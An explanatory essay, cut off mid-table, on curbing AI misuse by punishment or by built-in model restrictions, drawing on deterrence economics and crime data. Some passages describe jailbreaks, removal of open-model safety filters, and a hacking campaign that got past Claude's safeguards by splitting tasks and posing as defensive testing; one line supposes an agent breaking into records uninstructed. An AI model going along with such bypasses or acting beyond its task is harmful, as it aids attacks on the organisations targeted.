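# Preventing AI Misuse: Punishment After the Fact or Restrictions Built into Models

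## What are the two approaches to AI misuse?

AI misuse is the intentional use of an AI system to cause harm. People clone voices to defraud strangers, fabricate sexual images of people they know, write malicious software and look for help with weapons. Societies have two broad ways to limit misuse. After-the-fact deterrence, which lawyers call ex post, threatens people with punishment or damages if they commit a harmful act. Built-in restrictions, or ex ante measures, are built into an AI model or the service that runs it, and they block or limit harmful use before it happens.

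Societies usually respond to deliberate wrongdoing by punishing it afterward. Anderljung and Hazell (2023) observe in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* that police mostly find and punish crimes and seldom pre-empt them. One reason is that a court looking back at an act can learn who did it, to whom and with what result, while a chatbot's developer often has only the words of a request. A question about how best to hack a particular network may come from a criminal or from the network's own security staff. But societies also restrict some tools in advance. Drone makers program their aircraft to hover at the edge of forbidden zones, and an international treaty restricts the ingredients of chemical weapons.

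Unlike the makers of most tools, such as knives, the company that runs a chatbot handles every request its users make, so it has an opportunity to step in.

### What counts as misuse

Anderljung and Hazell define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes". The word "intentional" excludes accidents and incompetence, such as a doctor wrongly trusting a chatbot's answer about a dose. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) similarly separate misuse from malfunctions, in which a system fails or behaves in unexpected and harmful ways, and from systemic risks such as job losses, which come from AI spreading through the economy. They add that a single risk can fall into several of these categories.

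AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, make it harder to tell misuse from malfunction. A user who tells an agent to break into a hospital's records is misusing it, but an agent that breaks in uninstructed while doing a harmless task is malfunctioning. Threatening the user with prison would achieve little in the second case, since the user never meant any harm.

What counts as harmful is partly a political question. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a primer for lawmakers by Curl and Rozenshtein, points out that a faked picture of a politician may be satire or deception depending on how people share and receive it. Anderljung and Hazell acknowledge this difficulty and limit themselves to cases that large parts of society would recognise as harmful. Some of their cases involve governments, such as China's use of AI to surveil the Uyghur population. But a government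 that controls its own prosecutors has little reason to fear prosecution, so the choice between punishment and restriction mainly concerns misuse by private individuals and groups.

### Three people who might misuse AI

A fraudster living abroad, far from the police of his victims' country, might use a voice-cloning tool to phone people and pose as a relative in trouble. Bengio and colleagues describe documented cases of such fraud, in which ordinary people sent money to impostors and company executives authorised transfers of millions. In one study they cite, listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker 80% of the time. The loss is mostly money, which someone could in principle pay back, but the fraudster is hard to find and bring to court.

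Schools have reported teenagers using "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary picture into a realistic nude, on photographs of classmates. The victims in the reported cases are mostly girls, though nobody knows how common such incidents are. The culprit is often someone the victim knows. A teenager may think of the picture as a joke and give no thought to the law. Labeling the image as fake doesn't help much, because a sexual image of a child does harm even when everyone who sees it knows that a machine made it.

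The last case is a person who wants to build a biological weapon but lacks the training and turns to an AI model for laboratory advice. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that on some standard tests, AI capabilities with potential for biological and chemical misuse now exceed those of experts with doctorates, and that users can consistently get around the safeguards. It remains uncertain how much the difficulty of obtaining materials still holds such a person back. If the attempt succeeded, no prison sentence or award of damages would come close to matching the harm.

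### The Misuse Chain

Anderljung and Hazell describe misuse as a sequence called the Misuse Chain. Someone gains the capability to do harm and misuses it, the misuse causes harm, and society responds. Governments and companies can intervene at any of these stages.

Causing harm with AI usually also requires things that have nothing to do with AI. Someone seeking a biological weapon needs materials as well as instructions, and a propagandist needs social media accounts that look genuine. A government can therefore make these things harder to get instead of restricting the model, for instance by requiring companies that synthesise chemicals to screen their orders.

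After misuse occurs, platforms can still limit the damage by comparing uploads with a database of known abusive images and removing the matches, and email providers can do so by screening out fraudulent messages. The last step is the response, which may be a prosecution, compensation or a change in the rules. In 2019 a Harvard student used GPT-2, an early language model, to submit 1,001 comments to a consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme, and officials took them seriously until the student admitted what he had done. The US government's portal for public comments later added tests to distinguish people from programs, partly because of that episode.

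| Step in the chain | Technical tools | Legal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains a capability | Filtered training data, refusals, blocked requests, identity checks | Rules that require safeguards, export controls, limits on dangerous materials |
| The person misuses it | Monitoring of accounts, logs, watermarks | Penalties for attempts |
| Harm follows | Image matching, spam filters, labels on AI-generated content | Duties on platforms to remove content |
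| Society responds | Closure of accounts, tracing of content to its maker | Prosecution, suits against users, suits against developers |

Some measures taken before any misuse occurs are useful mainly because they help investigators afterward. A developer can keep a log of what its model produces and for whom, or add a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies content as AI-generated. Police with a warrant may then be able to trace a fraudulent message to an account. Anderljung and Hazell favour measures like these because they hardly affect honest users.

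### The legal tools

Criminal law punishes the user directly, and much of it already covers crimes committed with AI. In the United States, breaking into a computer network can bring up to ten years in prison, whether or not a chatbot wrote the code. Legislatures have created new offences where older statutes left gaps. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 US federal law, makes it a crime to publish AI-generated intimate images of a person without consent and requires online platforms to remove them.

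Punishment "after the fact" follows an act, whether or not the act has caused harm. Someone who tries to kill a person and fails, for example, can still be charged with attempted murder. A penalty for a dangerous act, regardless of whether harm follows, is an act-based sanction, while a harm-based sanction applies only if someone suffers harm. The distinction matters a great deal for someone trying to make a biological weapon, because an act-based sanction lets the police arrest them while they are still planning. It makes little difference for a voice-cloning fraudster, who does harm as soon as the fraud succeeds and can try again the next day.

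Victims can also sue the user for damages. They must first identify the person behind the online act, a step known as attribution, which can be slow, expensive or impossible. They must then prove that this person caused their loss, and even then he may be unable to pay for it. Defendants who are too poor to pay for the harm they cause are called judgment-proof, and the threat of a lawsuit does not fully deter them. Curl and Rozenshtein note that the costs of after-the-fact remedies fall first on victims, while developers pay the initial costs of prevention and typically pass them on to customers.

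The remaining option is to sue the company that made the model. Such a claim usually depends on whether the developer took reasonable care, and courts have yet to define what that means for AI. They would also have to decide how responsible the developer is for harm that another person chose to cause.

### The restrictions built into models and services

A developer can start by limiting what a model learns. OpenAI removed violent and sexual pictures from the training data for DALL-E 2, an image generator, because a model trained on few such pictures is worse at producing them. Developers can also try to suppress dangerous knowledge after training, though current methods are fragile and can damage the model's other abilities.

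In refusal training, a developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, such as one for bomb-making instructions. The developer can also add classifiers, smaller automated systems that check requests or answers and block those they judge harmful. Early filters of this sort were crude. When Anderljung and Hazell asked DALL-E 2 for a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat, they got a notice that the request might break the content policy.

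Finally, a developer can control who uses the model. It can verify customers' identities before granting access, a practice banks call "know your customer", and check them against lists of known scammers or suspected terrorists. It can also monitor how customers use the model. One odd request proves little, but an account that produces dozens of messages suited to fraud gives the developer grounds to investigate or cut off access.

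Users find jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that stop these restrictions from working. The restrictions also block harmless requests along with harmful ones, a problem Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff.

### Closed and open-weight models

Most of these restrictions depend on the developer's control over the model, and some developers give up more control than others. Control depends mainly on who has the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its answers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model without the developer.

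A closed model is one that users can reach only through its developer's service or an authorised host. They may use a chatbot application or an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model, or train it further on their own examples, without releasing the weights. The developer or host can still monitor every request and can fix a faulty safeguard for all users at once.

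An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and alter. People often call such models "open source", but that term requires more, including the training code and a licence with few conditions. With open weights, researchers can examine the model, small companies can adapt it to a local language or a specialised trade, and a hospital can run it without sending patients' data to anyone. But people can also alter the safeguards. Users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, could switch off its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. Nobody can recall the copies, and, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) explains, no central operator can monitor what people do with them.

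Closed models are generally more capable than open ones, but the Singapore Consensus estimates their lead at only 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. A restriction that exists only in closed models may therefore delay the person seeking a biological weapon. It does less to stop the teenager, whose app doesn't need anything close to the best model.

### When to act, and who decides

Arguments about misuse often confuse two questions. The first is whether to restrict a model in advance or rely on punishment, and the second is whether developers should make that decision voluntarily or the state should make it through regulation. Someone can consistently want chatbots to have strong filters and oppose a law that requires them.

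Curl and Rozenshtein's view on timing depends most on whether a harm is reversible and how fast it arrives. Compensation does little for someone whose injury is permanent, and a court cannot act in the hours before an election. But prevention requires someone to foresee the harm, which is difficult with a technology that has so many uses, and a rule written too early may forbid the wrong thing.

The decision about who may use a model can pass quickly from its developer to the government. In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It was a limited version of a more powerful model, Mythos 5, which Anthropic had chosen to tightly restrict because of cybersecurity fears, according to Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive*. Within days, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from giving foreigners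 access to either model, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), and Anthropic shut both off for everyone. The company said it understood the order to rest on a suspected jailbreak, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Anthropic objected to the government's handling of the matter, and in November it announced new versions of both models.

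The European Union has taken a different approach, with a general rule for one kind of harm. EU law has prohibited AI systems that generate intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) explains that providers may not put a system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against such content. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). So this rule also relies on the threat of punishment, but the threat applies to providers that leave out the safeguards as well as to people who misuse the system.

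Developer liability, the legal responsibility of a model's maker for harm done with the model, works in a similar way without specifying what the developer must build. Formally, it applies after the fact, when someone who has been harmed sues and may win damages. But a company that expects to pay for its users' misdeeds has a reason to prevent them by restricting the model in advance. Anderljung and Hazell find a precedent in the US Fair Credit Billing Act, which lets cardholders dispute unauthorised charges above $50. Much of the cost of fraud then falls on financial institutions, so they invest in security even though they did not commit the fraud. Victims of the fraudster abroad may have no prospect of payment unless they sue the developer, and they would need to show that more careful design would have stopped him.

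## When does the threat of punishment stop people?

A voice-cloning fraudster, a teenager with a "nudify" app and a person seeking a biological weapon would respond differently to the same threat of prison. Deterrence theory helps explain why by treating an offence as a choice in which a person weighs expected gains against expected losses.

### Weighing the gain against the penalty

Suppose an offence would bring someone a gain, g, and would cost him c in time, money and effort. If no law forbade it, he would go ahead whenever g was larger than c. Now suppose that courts impose a penalty, s, on anyone they convict, and that the probability of conviction is p. If he committed the offence many times, he would lose p × s per offence on average, which economists call the expected sanction. He therefore offends if

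g − c > p × s

By this formula, a 20% chance of a $1,000 fine deters as much as a 40% chance of a $500 fine, because the expected sanction is $200 in both cases. That holds for someone who cares only about his average loss. *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law* (Shavell, 2003) explains that a risk-averse person is deterred more by the 20% chance of a $1,000 fine, because losing $1,000 hurts him more than twice as much as losing $500.

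The modern form of the theory comes from *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay the economist Gary Becker first published in 1968. Becker argued that criminals have the same basic motives as other people but face different benefits and costs. The cost of an offence includes what the offender could have earned in that time, so better-paid legal work can deter crime too.

Becker proposed that society should minimise the sum of the damage from crime, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of punishing them. Because enforcement and prisons cost money, the ideal number of crimes may not be zero. Police officers are expensive, whereas a fine costs society almost nothing, because it only moves money from the offender to the state. A government can therefore save money by catching fewer people and fining them more. In Shavell's example, a 10% chance of a $1,000 fine, a 5% chance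 of $2,000 and a 1% chance of $10,000 all have an expected value of $100, but the last needs the fewest police. Taken to its extreme, this reasoning leads to fines that take everything an offender owns, imposed very rarely.

If the probability of conviction is fixed, the best fine is the harm divided by that probability, or h/p. *Law, Public Enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008) traces this rule to the eighteenth-century philosopher Jeremy Bentham. An offence that does $100 of harm calls for a $200 fine if courts convict half of all offenders, and a $400 fine if they convict a quarter. In both cases, offenders pay an average of $100 per offence, which equals the harm.

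### Where the fraudster's money runs out

Suppose each successful call brings the fraudster abroad $2,000 and costs him $200 in time and software, so he clears $1,800. If his chance of conviction is 1% per fraud, the penalty must exceed $1,800 divided by 0.01, or $180,000, to deter him. If each fraud does $2,500 of harm, counting the victim's distress and wasted time, the fine under the h/p rule is higher, at $250,000.

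But he owns only $20,000, so a court can take no more than that, and a 1% chance of losing it amounts to an expected fine of $200. He comes out $1,600 ahead on average with each fraud, even if the law sets the fine at a million dollars. To deter him with fines alone, the authorities would have to raise his chance of conviction above 9%.

The judgment-proof problem, in which wrongdoers cannot pay what they owe, affects lawsuits as well as fines. *Optimal Enforcement of Safety Law* (Van den Bergh and Visscher, 2008) describes two further weaknesses of lawsuits. The first is that many victims never sue, because they cannot prove their case or because suing would cost more than they could win. Courts could make up for this by multiplying the damages in the cases that are brought, but many countries do not allow it, and it does not help when a defendant cannot pay even the basic amount. The second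 is that courts tend to award too little for losses that are hard to price, such as pain or death. One remedy for defendants' inability to pay is to hold a richer party liable, as the law does when it makes employers responsible for their employees, provided that the richer party has some control over the wrongdoer.

Prison is the usual punishment for offenders without money. Polinsky and Shavell recommend using up a person's wealth through fines before turning to prison, which is expensive for the state and also harms the prisoner. If the fraudster would pay $50,000 to avoid a year in prison, a sentence of a little over three years plus the loss of his savings would add up to $180,000. In practice the sentence would have to be longer, because people give less weight to years in the distant future, and Polinsky and Shavell note that this is thought to be especially true of criminals.

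Another problem with harsh penalties for minor offences is that most people think a punishment should fit the seriousness of the act, whatever the odds of catching the culprit. Shavell's example is littering, for which a fine of $10 or $20 might seem fair even if the formula called for $200. Harsh penalties also remove the incentive to stop at a lesser offence. If kidnapping already carries the maximum sentence, killing the victim adds nothing to the kidnapper's punishment.

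### Before the act, after the act or after the harm

A government that cannot make the penalty large enough can act at a different time. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, distinguishes three points at which the law can step in. It can prevent an act, as when a town fences off a reservoir so that nobody can pollute it. It can punish the act, or it can wait for harm and then impose a penalty or damages. Refusals, classifiers and identity checks are forms of prevention, though private companies usually build them.

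The best time to intervene depends partly on who knows more about the danger. If officials cannot tell how risky an act is, Shavell favours waiting, because harm is evidence that the act was dangerous. If they know only the general kind of act a person may commit, they should punish the bad version rather than ban the whole category. His example is a state that lets people carry guns but punishes anyone who waves one about menacingly. A chatbot's developer is in a similar position, because it often cannot tell why a user is asking. The argument favours acting earlier when officials know more than the public. Someone who does not know that an insecticide causes cancer will not respond to a penalty for the harm it does, so the state should ban the product or warn people about it.

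Penalties may also fail to deter people who own too little. Shavell imagines an act that brings a person a benefit of 50 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, so society would prefer that he not do it. If the law penalises him only when harm occurs, he faces a 10% chance of losing whatever he owns. That threat matches his benefit only if he owns at least 500, since 10% of 500 is 50. If the law instead penalises the act itself every time, he will be deterred as long as he owns at least 50, a tenth as much.

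The previous example assumes that the authorities impose a penalty every time. Van den Bergh and Visscher report another of Shavell's examples, from 1993, in which the authorities have only a 30% chance of imposing any penalty. An act again brings a benefit of 50, it causes harm 20% of the time, and the largest possible penalty is 100. The expected penalty is 30 if the authorities punish the act itself and 6 if they punish only when harm occurs, so neither outweighs the benefit. To deter the act, the penalty would have to exceed about 167 for the act or 833 for the harm. When the authorities can't impose either penalty, the remaining option is prevention.

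A law against preparing a biological attack therefore deters people only if the police have a reasonable chance of discovering the preparations. If the police discover them, arresting the planner stops him even if the threat of arrest did not deter him.

The last consideration is administrative cost. A fence around a reservoir is cheaper than a squad of officers watching for polluters. But preventing bad driving would once have required a police officer in every car, which Shavell calls absurdly expensive, so societies punish bad drivers instead. Waiting until harm occurs before punishing also saves money, because most risky acts cause no harm and the authorities can ignore them.

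Technology can change which method is cheapest. In 2008, Van den Bergh and Visscher pointed to speed limiters that use satellite positioning and to locks that stop a drunk driver from starting a car. A classifier that reads every request to a chatbot works like Shavell's officer in every car, but costs far less per check. However, Van den Bergh and Visscher also count the loss of privacy against close surveillance, and a classifier stops some people who meant no harm.

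Shavell had earlier applied similar reasoning to accidents. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four things that should decide between letting victims sue and regulating safety in advance:

- whether the regulator or the people running the risk know more about it;
- whether those who cause harm could pay for it in full;
- whether they would face a lawsuit at all;
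- how much each system costs to run.

Regulation has the advantage when people who cause harm can't pay for it or are unlikely to be sued, but poorly informed regulators are a reason to prefer liability. AI misuse often combines all three conditions, because culprits are hard to find, unable to pay and much better informed about their own intentions than anyone else. This is partly why Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), which finds that using liability and regulation together is generally best, is relevant here.

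### Catching more people or punishing them harder

In practice, offenders respond much more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the penalty, although doubling either has the same effect in the formula. *Deterrence* (2013), a research review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, found that increases in police presence consistently deterred crime, while lengthening already long prison sentences had at most a modest effect.

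Nagin described the main experiments and comparisons in a later chapter, also called *Deterrence*. One of them tested California's "three strikes" law, under which a third serious conviction brings at least 25 years in prison. Helland and Tabarrok compared people who had two such convictions with people who had been tried for a second serious offence but convicted of a lesser one. The two groups were alike in age, race and time served, but only the first faced the 25-year minimum if convicted again. The first group's arrest rate was about 20% lower. The extra years in prison probably cost far more than the prevented crimes would have.

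Other researchers found no effect from harsher penalties. In Florida, offenders move from the juvenile courts to the much tougher adult courts on their eighteenth birthday. Lee and McCrary searched individual criminal records for a sudden fall in offending at that age, and found a drop so small that it could easily have been chance. Hjalmarsson studied the same change using a national survey. Young men who reached adult age thought their risk of jail for stealing a car had risen by 5.2 percentage points, but she found no convincing evidence that they changed their behaviour. A programme in Richmond, Virginia, that threatened felons with much longer federal sentences for gun crimes also had no apparent effect.

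The certainty of punishment made a larger difference. In Minneapolis, where 3% of addresses and intersections produced half of all calls to the police, Sherman and Weisburd randomly chose some of the worst places to get roughly double the usual patrols. Calls about crime fell by 6% to 13% compared with similar places with ordinary patrols. Crime also fell in the centre of Washington, D.C., when terrorism alerts brought more police there. In a randomised trial with people who owed court fines, the imminent threat of even a short jail stay was a powerful incentive to pay. A penalty has to be unpleasant, but it doesn't have to be severe if it is nearly certain.

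Nagin's conclusion is narrower than the usual slogan about the certainty of punishment. The evidence is about the risk of arrest, and there is little on the risk of prison after arrest. Arrest alone may deter people, because they can lose their reputation, their job and their family's respect. For a teenager who might make a fake nude of a classmate, the near certainty that his parents and school would find out may matter more than the maximum sentence.

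Two explanations of the pattern fit the theory. Becker showed that offenders who enjoy risk would respond more to the odds of conviction than to the size of the penalty. Shavell suggests that large penalties lose their deterrent effect because people cannot pay them. The second explanation fits the fraudster with $20,000. Raising the fine would not deter that person any further, but raising the odds of conviction would.

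It is less clear how far these results apply to AI misuse. Nagin thinks police deter crime mainly by being visibly present, and he found little evidence that faster responses or better investigations deter it. But no police officer is visibly present when someone commits fraud at a computer. In September 1944, German soldiers occupying Denmark arrested the country's entire police force. Robbery rose sharply, but fraud was less affected, possibly because visible police had never done much to prevent it.

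Later work from the same country gives more reason for optimism. Anker, Doleac and Landersø (2021), in *The Effects of DNA Databases on the Deterrence and Detection of Offenders*, studied a large expansion of Denmark's DNA database, which made it easier for police to identify registered offenders if they committed another crime. Registration reduced reoffending within the following year by up to 42%. They estimated that a 1% rise in the probability of detection cut crime by more than 2%. Registered offenders had reason to expect that police would identify them after a crime, and a developer can create a similar expectation by verifying its customers and keeping logs of their requests. The comparison is limited because a chatbot user can open another account, whereas an offender cannot change his DNA.

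Other research also supports the contrast between certainty and severity. In *Criminal Deterrence*, Chalfin and McCrary (2017) reviewed about twenty years of economic research and found the evidence for deterrence mixed overall. They found considerable evidence that crime responds to police and to good job opportunities, but far less that it responds to the severity of punishment.

### Who is not deterred

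The formula assumes that people weigh its terms before they act. Some do not, and for others one of those terms is close to zero.

Impulsive people think little about next year, let alone the later years of a prison sentence. People are also bad at judging small probabilities, and Shavell notes that they sometimes exaggerate them and sometimes ignore them. According to the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department, even draconian punishment is ineffective against criminals who think they are unlikely to be caught. A teenager who makes a fake nude as a joke may not know that it is a crime or realize how much it will hurt. Van den Bergh and Visscher argue that only prevention can work when a person knows neither that an act is dangerous nor that it is forbidden. For the teenager, a lesson at school might also work, since it could teach him both.

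A suicidal attacker has already accepted a loss greater than any court could impose. Van den Bergh and Visscher regard prevention as the only real option against suicide bombers, even though it is expensive and intrudes on everyone's privacy. Someone who releases a pathogen and expects to die from it would be no easier to deter.

The economist Bryan Caplan, whose work Van den Bergh and Visscher discuss, distinguishes sympathisers, who favour terrorism but act much like other people, from active terrorists and from those willing to die. Active terrorists may hold badly mistaken beliefs, but they still respond to risk, and they abandon a type of attack if the police catch too many of the people who try it. So ideological commitment raises a fanatic's gain, g, without making him indifferent to p and s. It may take a much larger threat to stop him, and he may switch to another method instead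 of giving up.

Someone who doesn't fear punishment usually still needs help from people who do. Garoupa, Klick and Parisi propose freezing terrorist organisations' bank accounts, threatening their financial backers and offering leniency to members who inform on the others. They also suggest penalising a terrorist's group or family so that its members watch him more closely, but this would punish people who had done nothing and would fail if they supported him. These measures would do little against a person who works alone with a laptop. If an AI model can replace the chemist or programmer he would once have had to recruit, he also has no accomplice who might get scared or talk to the police.

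A hacker who works for a government, or is sheltered by one, has almost no chance of conviction as long as he stays at home, so even a thirty-year sentence adds almost nothing to the punishment he can expect. Other countries can threaten the government that protects him, but that means trying to deter a different party, with its own gains and losses.

### How AI changes the sum

AI reduces c, the cost of an offence. The fraudster no longer needs to imitate a voice himself or spend hours composing a story for each victim. This hardly matters for the $2,000 fraud, which already paid well, but it matters more for smaller frauds that were once not worth the trouble.

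Suppose the fraudster considers a trick that would bring in only $350. At the old cost of $200, he would make $150, which is less than his expected fine of $200, so he leaves it alone. If AI cuts his cost to $20 while the law, the police and his character stay the same, he would make $330, so he goes ahead.

The chance of conviction may then fall as well. Becker measured the output of police and courts by the number of offences they clear with a conviction, which equals p multiplied by the number of offences. If that output stays fixed, p must fall as offences rise. A force that can secure 100 convictions a year convicts 1% of offenders when there are 10,000 offences and 0.5% when there are 20,000. With invented figures again, the $350 fraud looks like this:

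| | Before AI | With AI | With AI and twice as many offences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takings | $350 | $350 | $350 |
| Cost of the attempt | $200 | $20 | $20 |
| Chance of conviction | 1% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Expected loss of his $20,000 | $200 | $200 | $100 |
| Average result for the fraudster | −$50 | +$130 | +$230 |

Each new offender slightly lowers the next one's risk of punishment, so violations can keep increasing. Nyborg and Telle, as summarised by Van den Bergh and Visscher, found a tipping point in a model of Norwegian environmental regulation where the regulator had a limited budget for prosecutions. Every firm preferred to obey until the number of violators passed a critical level, when the threat to each firm became so weak that every firm preferred to break the rules. Social disapproval also weakened as violations became more common, since it is harder to shame people for something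 that many others do.

A government could respond by hiring more investigators. To keep the chance of conviction at 1% after offences doubled, it would need twice as many convictions, and Becker expected the cost of policing to rise with them. But he also expected advances in technology such as fingerprinting, wiretapping and computers to make policing cheaper. AI could also help investigators by sorting through evidence or linking frauds that share a culprit. Becker's equation shows what happens if offenders gain faster than the police, but it doesn't predict whether they will.

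Built-in restrictions, such as refusals and identity checks, change the other side of the formula by raising the cost of an attempt. The fraudster bears that cost on every call, whether or not anyone finds him and however little he owns. If a restriction pushed his cost back up to $200, he would again make only $150 from the $350 trick. A 1% chance of losing $20,000 would then deter him, but a 0.5% chance would not.

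## Can anonymous and foreign users be caught?

The voice-cloning fraudster in the earlier example was assumed to have a 1% chance of conviction for each fraud. Judging by official statistics, that was probably too high. Before a court can sentence him, a victim has to notice the fraud and report it, and the police have to link it to an account with an AI company. The company must have records and hand them over, investigators must work out who was using the account, and some country must arrest him. If any of these steps fails, the case ends unless the police have another lead.

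### Most cases end early

Many crimes are never reported to the police. The Office for National Statistics asks a large sample of people in England and Wales which crimes they have suffered, whether or not they reported them. Its *Crime in England and Wales* (2026) estimates that there were 4.5 million frauds in the year to June 2026. The national reporting service received 348,944 reports directly, about 8% of that number.

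Victims often have little reason to report. In *Fraud and Computer Misuse in England and Wales* (2026), which covers the year to March 2025, ONS found that 70% of frauds with a financial loss cost the victim less than £250, and that victims of 70% of frauds with a loss got all their money back. In 79% of all frauds, the victim had no contact with the offender and so would have had little to tell the police about them.

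Police forces then investigate only a small share of the reports, because a central bureau screens out those without a workable lead. The table combines the survey with police figures from the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025* (2025).

| England and Wales, year to March 2025 | Fraud | Computer misuse (mostly hacking) |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents estimated from the survey | 4.2 million | 692,000 |
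| Offences recorded | 1,225,778 | 55,576 |
| Offences referred to police forces | 50,715 | 2,202 |
| Offences closed with a charge or summons | 5,530 | 61 |

These rows count slightly different things. The survey covers only people in private households, whereas the recorded frauds include many that banks and other businesses passed on. The charges are from cases police closed during the year, some of which began earlier, and a charge is not a conviction. As a rough guide, police brought one charge for every 222 recorded frauds and one for every 760 estimated frauds. For computer misuse, they brought one for every 911 recorded offences and about one for every 11,300 estimated offences. The true charge rates may be slightly higher, because London's Metropolitan Police had trouble submitting its data.

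Hacking and fraud cases that reach a police force tend to fail for different reasons. Police closed 68% of computer misuse cases without identifying a suspect, compared with 29% of fraud cases. In another 30% of fraud cases, they had a suspect and a victim willing to cooperate but not enough evidence.

A small risk can still add up for someone who offends often. If each fraud carried a 1-in-760 chance of a charge, a person who committed 500 frauds would have a 48% chance of being charged at least once. But when deciding whether to make another phone call, that person weighs the risk of that call, which would still seem close to zero.

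### From the harm to an account, and from the account to a person

Suppose the police do take up the fraudster's case. They have a phone number, the bank account that received the money, and perhaps a recording. They can't tell from this evidence which AI model he used unless the developer watermarked the audio. They may never look for AI records, and the bank account is often the better lead.

In October 2025, Forbes described a case in which US agents were trying to identify the administrator of child abuse websites, who had told an undercover agent about some harmless things he had asked ChatGPT to write. The agents obtained a warrant, apparently the first of its kind, that required OpenAI to tell them who had entered those prompts. But they identified their suspect from remarks he had made about his life, including his links to the US military, and the chat records were only additional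 evidence.

AI records are easiest to trace to a culprit who was never anonymous. In 2025, according to local news reports, police in Florida arrested a 13-year-old boy who had asked ChatGPT on a school device how to kill a friend in class. He said he was only "trolling". Monitoring software had alerted the school, which knew whose account it was.

Even if the police know which company to ask, the records may no longer exist. OpenAI's usual policy is to erase a conversation within 30 days after a user deletes it, and a model running on a private computer leaves no records with any provider. Police in another country normally have to send their request through their own government and then the government of the provider's country, which can take months. The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, lets them ask for the data to be preserved in the meantime.

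The records may then lead only to a false name, a stolen payment card and an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) points out that one person can appear under several IP addresses and that many devices can share one. But offenders make mistakes. The paper mentions a man who ran an illegal attack service and was arrested in 2018. Investigators started from his account at Cloudflare, an internet security company, and found that it was linked to his Google account.

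Finally, some country has to put the offender on trial. Many governments, including Russia's, do not extradite their own citizens, so the victim's country depends on the local police being willing to pursue a crime against foreigners. Sometimes the victim's country can reach only an accomplice. In July 2025 a US court sentenced an Arizona woman to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean workers get remote jobs at more than 300 American companies under stolen identities, according to the US Justice Department. Most of the workers were beyond the reach of US authorities.

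The next table shows how quickly these losses add up. The first two rates are close to the figures for England and Wales, and the others are invented. Each rate applies only to the cases left after the previous step.

| Step | Share of cases that survive it | Cases left from 40,000 frauds |
|---|---|---|
| The victim notices and reports the fraud | 10% | 4,000 |
| The police investigate | 5% | 200 |
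| They link the fraud to an AI account | 20% | 40 |
| The provider has records and hands them over | 50% | 20 |
| The account leads to a real person | 25% | 5 |
| A court convicts that person | 20% | 1 |

One conviction in 40,000 frauds is a 0.0025% chance. The real chance is higher because police can also follow the money or the phone number. But a moderate failure rate at each step nearly eliminates the threat of punishment.

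A teenager who uses a "nudify" app on classmates is much easier to identify than an anonymous or foreign user. If half of the victims told an adult, and classmates knew who had shared the picture in 80% of those cases, adults would identify 40% of the culprits without an AI company's help.

### Detection without punishment

An AI company can sometimes detect misuse that no victim has noticed. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a hacking campaign that it had discovered in mid-September. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They succeeded in a few cases.

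The hackers got around Claude's training by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked harmless and by telling Claude it was working for a security firm on defensive tests. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at only a few decisions in each attack. Over the following ten days, the company closed the accounts, warned the organisations affected and shared what it had learned with the authorities.

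Anthropic announced no arrests and named no hackers in its report. It attributed the attack to a government, which is enough for a diplomatic protest or sanctions but not for a trial. Detecting the attack was still useful as prevention rather than punishment, because it interrupted the campaign and let the targets protect themselves.

Offenders who don't work for a government can also be detected without being punished. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and had demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. The company closed the accounts and passed technical details to the authorities, but again reported no arrest. The lack of an announced arrest does not prove that an offender escaped, because charges can come years later and some investigations stay secret,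 but in the meantime other criminals see no one punished.

### Does enforcement deter people who feel anonymous?

Some of the best evidence comes from denial-of-service attacks, in which someone floods a website or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters carry out these attacks for customers, typically for $10 to $20 a month. Many customers are teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game, and many wrongly think the attacks are legal. Like users of nudify apps, they need no skill because they buy the ability to do harm from someone else. Researchers can count the attacks, which is rarely possible with other crimes.

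Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters* (2019), counted booters' attacks with decoy computers that booters unknowingly tried to use, and checked the results against the totals that booters publish. They modelled weekly attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for the rising trend and the time of year. They found five periods when attacks fell well below the expected level, and matched each to a widely reported event.

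| Event | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| A large hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
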